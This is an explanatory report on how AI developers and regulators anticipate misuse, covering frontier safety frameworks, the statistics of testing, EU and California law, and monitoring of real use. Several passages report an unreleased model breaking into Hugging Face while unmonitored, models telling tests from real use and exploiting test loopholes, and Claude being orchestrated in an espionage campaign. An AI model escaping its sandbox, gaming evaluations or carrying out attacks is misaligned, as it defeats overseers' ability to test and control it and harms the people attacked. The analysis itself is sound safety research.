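Farsight, a tool that Zijie Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, helps people identify possible harms when they build an application by writing instructions for a language model. It reads the instructions, shows news stories about related AI incidents, and uses a language model to suggest uses, people affected and possible harms, which the builder can edit. Wang and his colleagues tested it with 42 builders. After using it, the builders were better at identifying harms on their own, and they found it more useful than existing guides. The improvement is stronger evidence than interviews in which users say they are satisfied, because it measures what people could do without the tool. But the test ended once the builders had listed possible harms, so it did not show which applications went on to harm anyone.

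In 2025 Rao and colleagues found that only 14 per cent of the model cards they examined, which are short documents describing published models, mentioned risks. In nearly all of those, the text about risks was copied from a small number of other cards. The team's tool, RiskRAG, drafts a risk report from about 450,000 model cards and 600 real incidents. In a study of 50 developers, most preferred its reports to ordinary model cards. A further study, of 115 developers, designers and media workers, found that the reports made people choose between models more carefully.

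In 2024, Mun and colleagues asked 295 members of the public from varied backgrounds to suggest uses for AI and describe what harm might result from building or not building them. Participants thought more about personal life and society than about business. They also raised harms that complemented the experts' lists, such as a loss of trust in institutions. A company's engineers would be unlikely to produce the same list, which is a good reason to ask outsiders, although the harms that many people worry about are not necessarily likely to happen.

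### Are longer lists better forecasts?

These studies mostly measure how many harms people list, how varied or plausible the harms seem, and whether people like the tool. All of these could improve without people getting better at foreseeing harm. Saeri and colleagues cite a review that found 1,725 risks in 74 existing frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 types. A developer that copied out all 1,725 would have excellent coverage but still not know what to do about them.

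A longer list can help if it contains a harm that the developer would otherwise have missed and could easily prevent. But staff who have 800 harms to review may give the serious ones no more attention than the silly ones. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to rank or weight the entries and compare them with what happened. Before a model is released, they could have one group of developers list harms with a tool and another without it, with the same limit on entries, and then match the lists to incidents a year later.

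Testing tools on past incidents is likely to overstate their accuracy, although it would save the year. The training data of a language model trained in 2026 probably includes reports about the Grok images, so if the model "predicts" them for an image editor, it may only be reproducing what was in those reports. This resembles hindsight bias in people, but it is even harder to check whether a model has followed an instruction to ignore such information. Researchers could use an older model whose training data ended before the incidents, but it would also be less capable.

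Tools that show people past incidents have a related limit, in that they help less with new kinds of harm. They should be good at reminding developers of harms that have already happened to others, which is useful because many harmful uses are repeats. Such a reminder would have been enough for xAI. But the developers of GPT-3 had few earlier incidents to consult, and they could have learned little about medical spam written by a language model from a tool built on news stories.

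## Testing and risk assessment before a model is released

The largest AI developers now have written procedures for choosing which dangers to look for, testing new models for them, and deciding which safeguards a model needs. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Most of this work is voluntary, though laws in Europe and California now require the biggest developers to do some of it.

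The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are mainly about catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic. They were not written to catch the most common harmful uses so far, such as spam, fraud and sexual deepfakes.

### From a danger to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the usual sequence, which starts with choosing broad categories of danger to track. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Only the first two are mainly about misuse.

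OpenAI then writes a threat model for each category, which describes how someone could use the model to cause a disaster. In biology, one threat is a novice with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon but lacks the skill. Testers need this level of detail to know what to test.

OpenAI sets capability thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making known weapons than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

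OpenAI then runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers, and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. The biology tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to the weapon's release. Testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, using a version that rarely refuses and the best scaffolding available. They may also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials.

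A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical needs them even during development. Staff list the ways the planned release could plausibly lead to disaster, match each one to safeguards, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. They might train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor accounts, or give access only to people they trust. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

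### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for misuse. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few hundred specialists who can now develop new weapons of this kind. The remaining thresholds concern AI that might sabotage its developers' work and AI that automates research.

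Anthropic is more reluctant than OpenAI to set its tests in advance. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the threats it has considered, its evidence, its safeguards, the remaining risk, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic's original policy was stricter and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but under the new policy Anthropic could foresee a danger, describe it accurately in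 a Risk Report, and continue anyway. GovAI also notes that the reports depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows a sequence much like OpenAI's. Its misuse thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that cause severe harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks have no threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches a threshold.

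### Which harms qualify

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and testers must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that people could not have caused it as cheaply or on the same scale with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

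This leaves out a great deal, including the Grok images, which were plausible and easy to test for. They might even count as new, because earlier tools could not produce them in such numbers. But they killed nobody, so they fall far short of severe, as do the fake psychological reports about Jane Doe. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would probably fail for another reason as well, because it develops slowly enough for a company to respond.

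OpenAI and Anthropic leave these harms to other policies. OpenAI says its other safety measures address many less severe risks, and Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy and its research on social effects. A separate procedure for catastrophes is reasonable, because staff who also handle spam may give too little attention to epidemics. But ordinary harms may then get a less rigorous procedure. When OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, the tests that could stop a launch mostly measured other things.

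The measurability requirement is harder to defend, because a danger is no less serious when nobody knows how to measure it, and may be more so. OpenAI partly addresses this by keeping a second list of research categories, which includes nuclear weapons and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. It studies these but does not put them through the full process it uses for the first list.

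OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The company still bans political manipulation and investigates influence operations, the misuse it had most feared from GPT-3.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. He would rather treat unknown dangers as a separate category, so that a company need not identify them first. The original framework (OpenAI, 2023) had included a process for finding unknown risks. Such a category could easily end up with nothing in it, but a company can prepare for surprises without naming them, for example by releasing a model gradually or leaving a wide margin of safety.

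### The break-in at Hugging Face

During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do and that "for AI, you should expect the unexpected."

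This case shows how a company can foresee a danger and fail to guard against it, although it was not a downstream use because no customer was involved. OpenAI had written in 2025 that a model able to get past its sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments for testing) and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. It had thus described the type of danger and how it could arise, but it did not realise that this model was already capable enough to need watching. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

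OpenAI did better with another model, Astra, whose dangerous ability it found through testing before release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had run the decisive tests only days earlier. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model had reached the threshold, since with the right tools Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

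OpenAI was less prepared for what came next, because it had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Under the framework, it should halt development of such a model until it has specified good enough safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August. By then it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped many Astra projects until they met a tougher security standard. It had also extended its monitoring, which uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

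In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally these would be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because AI models behave in new and complex ways at each level of ability.

### What a good test result can hide

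A low score on a dangerous-capability test may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on what people will later be able to do with the model. This matters most for models that other companies modify, since better scaffolding (the software built around a model) may become available months after the tests.

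Anthropic has had some difficulty with such testing. Reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted on its version-history page that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. The policy had also called for a safety margin, so that a model could grow sixfold in scale between tests without unexpectedly crossing a threshold, but the company found that it could not predict this margin with confidence and relied on rough estimates. In February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

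Models can also behave differently when they are tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers may therefore miss a dangerous ability.

Companies sometimes respond to this uncertainty by assuming the worst. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is a sensible way to handle a danger that is hard to measure, but the safeguards may also obstruct biologists doing legitimate work. In some cases they may have been unnecessary, since the novices in Active Site's trial gained no clear benefit from language models.

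### Why tests miss rare responses

Even a perfect tester with a perfectly honest model would miss some failures, because a popular model answers far more queries than anyone can test. Suppose it gives a harmful response to one query in 100 million. If p is that rate and N is the number of test queries, chosen at random from the kind that users send, then

chance of seeing at least one harmful response = 1 − (1 − p)^N

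| Queries | Expected harmful responses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 300 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

Suppose a model gives a harmful response to one query in 100 million. A test of 10,000 queries would have about one chance in 10,000 of revealing the problem, while a billion queries from the public would produce about ten harmful responses. A developer could therefore test carefully, find nothing, and still release a model that is nearly certain to produce a harmful response.

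One can also work backwards from a clean result. If 10,000 test queries produce no harmful responses, the highest rate that is still consistent with this at 95 per cent confidence is the p for which

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

If a model gives no harmful responses to 10,000 test queries, its true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of queries, which statisticians call the rule of three. The test result is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 harmful responses in a billion queries.

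A rich company could generate 300 million test responses, but then it would have to check them. If an automated checker wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would raise 30,000 false alarms alongside about three real failures.

Red-teaming, in which testers target a model's weak points instead of choosing queries at random, finds many failures that random testing would miss. But it does not measure how often those failures will occur in ordinary use, because ordinary users do not write like professional attackers. Malicious users can also keep trying. A prompt that works once in 1,000 attempts will probably look safe in a test, but someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

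None of this excuses a failure like Grok's, which was so common that a few dozen realistic tests should have revealed it.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, proposes a way to get more information from a small test. An ordinary test records only whether each query produced a harmful response. The paper's method estimates the probability that a query will produce one, called its elicitation probability. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, so a tester can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer even if the model never gives it. A query with a one-in-a-million chance of producing that answer and a query with a one-in-a-trillion chance would probably both pass an ordinary test, even though the first is a million times more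 likely to produce it.

The method uses these near misses to predict the worst query in a much larger set. It borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only about one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest one would expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues found that after two logarithms it rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of n:

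−log(−log p(n)) ≈ α + β log n

This is the same as

p(n) ≈ exp(−A n^(−β)), where A = e^(−α)

The developer estimates α and β from the highest probabilities in its test, then extends the line to the number of queries it expects after release.

Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in a million. An ordinary test of those 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing wrong. The natural logarithms of the two probabilities are −18.4 and −13.8, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplied the logarithm by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of a million queries will have a logarithm of about −5.8, or a probability of about 3 in 1,000.

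Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test had contained, and most misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough for a developer to tell whether it will see a failure every week or never.

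However, small errors in the slope can cause large errors in the forecast. Changing the multiplier in the example from 0.75 to 0.70 would make the forecast for a million queries about 9 in 1,000, and changing it to 0.80 would make it about 0.8 in 1,000. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would also extend the line twice as far, on a logarithmic scale, as Jones and colleagues showed to be reliable.

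The method assumes that the test queries resemble what people will send after release, but users invent new jailbreaks and put models to uses nobody tested. It also assumes that the pattern continues among the most extreme queries, where there is the least evidence. Calculating the probability of one harmful answer can also understate the danger, because a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways.

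Above all, the developer has to know which behaviour to look for. A company can use Jones and colleagues' method to learn that a model will occasionally explain how to make a nerve agent, but only if somebody thinks to test for that. OpenAI could not have used it to foresee the reports about Jane Doe.

### "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" in European law

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027.

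The definition suits a product built for one task, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose for a user to depart from, so the Act treats these models differently.

The Act imposes duties concerning "systemic risk" on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on the model. The impact must result from either the number of people the models reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

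These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them, including with fines, from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

The law therefore requires developers to look for large-scale harms, but not to anticipate every way a customer might hurt someone. One person using a model to stalk someone would not count. Generating millions of sexual images might count, as a threat to fundamental rights. But a developer could reply that much weaker models can make them too, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

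A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. They must also look for other systemic risks, using sources such as research and experience with similar models. For each risk they find, they write scenarios of how it could arise, then test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

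The code has already led OpenAI to look for more kinds of risk. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with these laws. The document lists harmful manipulation as a risk, a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and has not yet set risk levels for it, though it has for cyberattacks. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with influence operations than testing beforehand. Its experience with GPT-3 gives this some support, since it learned how people were using the model mainly by monitoring them.

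OpenAI also says that when it accepts a risk, it records the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. This is useful because it makes the company predict how its own judgment could fail. The record is also dated, so regulators could later compare it with what happened.

The rules leave a gap when other companies modify a model. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects very few of these companies to have their own duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company generally becomes responsible for a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning usually uses far less. In most cases, therefore, the original developer alone has a duty to anticipate systemic risks, even though it may not know about the modification. Williams and colleagues expect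 that regulators will have to make original developers reduce these risks, for example by restricting how customers can modify their models.

### "Foreseeable and material" risk in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks.

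SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

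These thresholds are much lower than OpenAI's own. OpenAI's figure of "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage is at least a hundred times California's. Anthropic defines catastrophe loosely, as something like a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers the legal definition in separate documents. A company could therefore comply fully with its own safety policy while neglecting a risk the law requires it to assess.

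The Californian definition is still narrow in other ways. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a million small frauds would not count, however much they cost in total. Nor would an ordinary cyberattack in which a person directs the model at every step. The duty also covers only foreseeable risks, but SB 53 does not require developers to prove that they searched for those risks thoroughly, and each developer writes its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking promises made in the framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but it may also lead them to promise less.

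## What records of real use show

A developer can only guess before release how people will use a model, but if the model runs on the developer's own servers, it can check records of actual use afterwards. These records can reveal uses that nobody predicted, and they make it harder for the developer to claim later that it did not know about them.

### Finding uses that nobody thought to test

Anthropic's staff could not read millions of messages a day, many of which contained private or confidential information. The company therefore built Clio, a system in which AI models summarise conversations so that people don't have to read them. It is meant to find "unknown unknowns", including risks the company did not anticipate (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

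Clio first uses a model to extract the main features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software then groups conversations with similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Finally, Clio arranges thousands of groups under broader headings. An analyst can start at "writing", notice a large group of conversations producing formulaic text for search engines, and investigate without having known what to look for.

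Clio uses four measures to protect privacy. It tells the model to leave out private details when describing a conversation and again when summarising a group. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model then removes any summary that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, challenges that protection.

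Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94 per cent in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This shows that Clio can sort ordinary topics, but it is weaker evidence that Clio can spot disguised misuse. Running it on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so a large developer could hardly cite cost as a reason not to use it.

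When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were together running a spam operation, so Anthropic banned them. Clio also exposed mistakes in the company's automated filters, which had flagged harmless discussions of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

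Clio is much better at finding pathways than single events. One man's reports about a former partner, for example, would probably not stand out. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding one example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

### What people do with ChatGPT

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues studied one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held since May 2024. Language models sorted the messages by topic, and no researcher read them. By July 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. Practical guidance, looking for information, and writing made up about 77 per cent of use.

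People's use of ChatGPT changed quickly, so even a perfect list of uses on the day of release would go out of date. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. Early users also sent more messages than before, and Chatterji and colleagues think this was partly because they were "slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities". OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks over time.

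Only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. An earlier ranking based on online posts had put therapy and companionship first, so anyone relying on such posts could have greatly overestimated this use. But users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9 per cent amounts to about 50 million messages a day.

The study provides almost no information about misuse. None of its 24 categories is for harmful requests, so a fraudulent letter would count as writing. Chatterji and colleagues also left out banned accounts, deleted conversations, business customers, and people who gave their age as under 18. These choices make sense for a study of ordinary use, but they exclude many of the people a study of harm would need to include.

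### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentages of users who showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The Decoder converted these percentages into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The last column of the table applies the 2025 percentages to a billion users, although the percentages may have changed.

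| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total. OpenAI also warns that rare conditions are hard to measure. Suppose 0.07 per cent of 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them, but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, would flag 504,000 people correctly and about 799,000 wrongly. Counting the flags would therefore give a rate of 0.16 per cent, more than twice the true figure.

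The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal, and to find out whether ChatGPT made them better or worse, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who did not use it. But OpenAI needs a plan for responding to users in crisis whether or not it caused the crisis.

OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians and changed the model. It estimates that responses below its own standards then became 65 per cent less common in conversations about suicide, psychosis or mania, and about 80 per cent less common in conversations about emotional reliance. It also added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. Six months earlier, it had released the flattering version of GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy.

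### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Developers can learn more about misuse from the accounts they ban. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The paper compared the activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that security teams use to describe how attackers behave. The catalogue divides 14 broad tactics, such as gathering information about a target, into specific techniques.

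Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity, and every one fitted an entry in the catalogue of techniques that attackers already used. Together, the accounts had used AI for all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points were for the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or potential effects. They added the points instead of multiplying them because multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who had built a working malicious program but had not yet used it. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

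The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). The median account used 16. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group was unusual because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack and choose the next step itself, a method the catalogue had no entry for.

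The catalogue covered every tactic and technique but missed what made this group so dangerous, which was how the attackers had joined the techniques together. Techniques are far more specific than "hacking", but each is only part of a pathway, so a more detailed list is not necessarily a better description of a harm. A safeguard that counted techniques would have treated the espionage group as fairly ordinary.

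Adding combinations to the catalogue would be impractical because 482 techniques make about 116,000 pairs and far more sequences. Guru and colleagues instead want new categories that cut across the existing ones, for behaviour such as a model selecting its own targets. Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. The 2018 report on malicious use had predicted that attackers would increasingly automate their work. That broad prediction came closer to describing the missing behaviour than the catalogue's hundreds of entries did.

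The perfect match is less impressive than it sounds, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts that they had enough detail to map onto the catalogue, then searched summaries of the activity for techniques. Behaviour that wasn't in the catalogue was unlikely to be recorded. The finding about orchestration relies heavily on one striking campaign.

The catalogue did contain a weaker warning sign. The 54 accounts that used AI to move between computers inside a network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The comparison is partly circular, because the scoring gave that activity a high weight.

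The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Attackers may have been getting more help from AI, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Anthropic has since updated its filters to look for the riskier techniques and is developing ways to detect attacks in which the model runs many steps by itself.

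### Counting incidents from news reports

People outside the companies rely mostly on public reports. The AI Incident Database collects alleged cases in which an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Human editors check each submission, which improves quality but slows the work. The database also over-represents famous cases and those covered by English-language media. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, automatically searches news in several languages and found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

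MIT researchers used a language model to classify the database's entries. They report that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation grew each year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. These figures can help a developer choose what to test, but a fake video of a celebrity is much more likely to make the news than a harmful private conversation.

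Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that such databases cannot measure risk without knowing how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents. Roughly,

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

The recorded total of incidents rose by 55 per cent in 2025. If AI use doubled over the same period, as ChatGPT's weekly users did between late 2024 and July 2025, and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, harm per use would have fallen by about 22 per cent. If journalists became less likely to report routine cases, harm per use could have risen. Chen and colleagues suggest expecting incomplete data, as public health officials do, and having expert panels judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached.

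The number of incidents also depends on what is treated as a single incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask how to count one model's failure that harms many people. For example, the millions of sexual images Grok generated could be counted as one incident or as millions.

### Forecasting the number of incidents

A team at a forecasting hackathon used the database to predict how many incidents of each type it would record each year until 2030. Their model estimated the yearly total from the past trend, with extra weight on recent years, and divided it among seven types. The median forecast rose from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. Malicious use was the largest type in the 2030 forecast, with 691 incidents, followed by misinformation with 419.

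To check the method, the team predicted each year from 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data.

| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 7% too low |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 19% too low |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 5% too low |

The average error was 10.6 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for a simple projection of recent growth. Even with part of the year's data, the team's forecast of 302 incidents for 2025 was 17 per cent below the 362 that Stanford HAI reports. Differences in counting may explain some of the gap, since the team's data had 215 incidents for 2024 and Stanford HAI gives 233. Still, all four forecasts were too low, like most forecasts of AI progress.

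The ranges deserve less trust than the totals. The totals for all three test years fell within the ranges, but the team had adjusted the width of the ranges until they did. Even ranges that contain the right answer only 60 per cent of the time would contain three in a row about one time in five. The published checks cover only the total, so how well the model predicts types of incident is unknown. Sidhu and colleagues say that incident analysis in AI safety is still at an early stage, while fields such as aviation and epidemiology already forecast incidents routinely.

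A developer could use these forecasts to decide how many investigators to hire. They are less helpful for anticipating a new use, because the model can only extend types that already exist. Sidhu and colleagues raise a similar problem with classification. If the categories predate modern language models, most of today's incidents end up under "other".

### What the records leave out

If Anthropic bans someone, that person can switch to a model with published weights and run it privately, so their later use won't appear in the company's data. Records from hosted models may therefore understate how common misuse is, especially among careful people.

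Even complete records would show only what people typed and what the model did. If someone asks for a persuasive letter and uses it to defraud a pensioner, the developer can see the letter but not the payment, which appears in the bank's records. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. They also found no widely used system for recording near misses, which industries such as aviation study to prevent accidents.

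Companies also choose what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages developers from releasing data about their users. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in 2025, with large gaps in disclosure about what happens after release. Outside researchers often depend on the companies' cooperation. When the research group Transluce tested how 77 versions of AI models respond to people in a mental-health crisis, it used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users realistic.

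The law now requires some reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition mostly covers catastrophes, stolen weights and models that escape control, so the crises in OpenAI's estimates would not ordinarily qualify. The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include even a single death to which an AI system contributed indirectly.

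### From foresight to knowledge

Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI could have predicted that suicidal people would talk to it, but could reasonably have been unsure how often this would happen. The company has had an estimate since October 2025. If the share of users stays near 0.15 per cent, more than a million suicidal people will use ChatGPT next week. OpenAI can no longer say that this use is unforeseeable, though it can still say that it could not identify a particular person or prevent a particular death.

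Publication spreads this knowledge to other companies. A developer that launches a general-purpose chatbot today can read OpenAI's figures, so it would have little excuse for not testing how the chatbot responds to someone in crisis. Anyone who offers a capable coding agent now knows that attackers may use it to carry out most of a break-in.

A developer can hold records of use without knowing what is in them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages cannot keep up. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At the volume of June 2025, that is about 1.3 million messages a day, and reading each for ten seconds would take some 450 people working eight-hour shifts. Automated systems therefore have to choose which messages a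 person sees, and they will miss some.

A company knows most about an individual once its system has flagged the account or someone has complained, as Jane Doe did. It then has to decide what to do about that person, which is why warnings matter so much in the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health. A court has now combined many of these lawsuits into a single proceeding in California.

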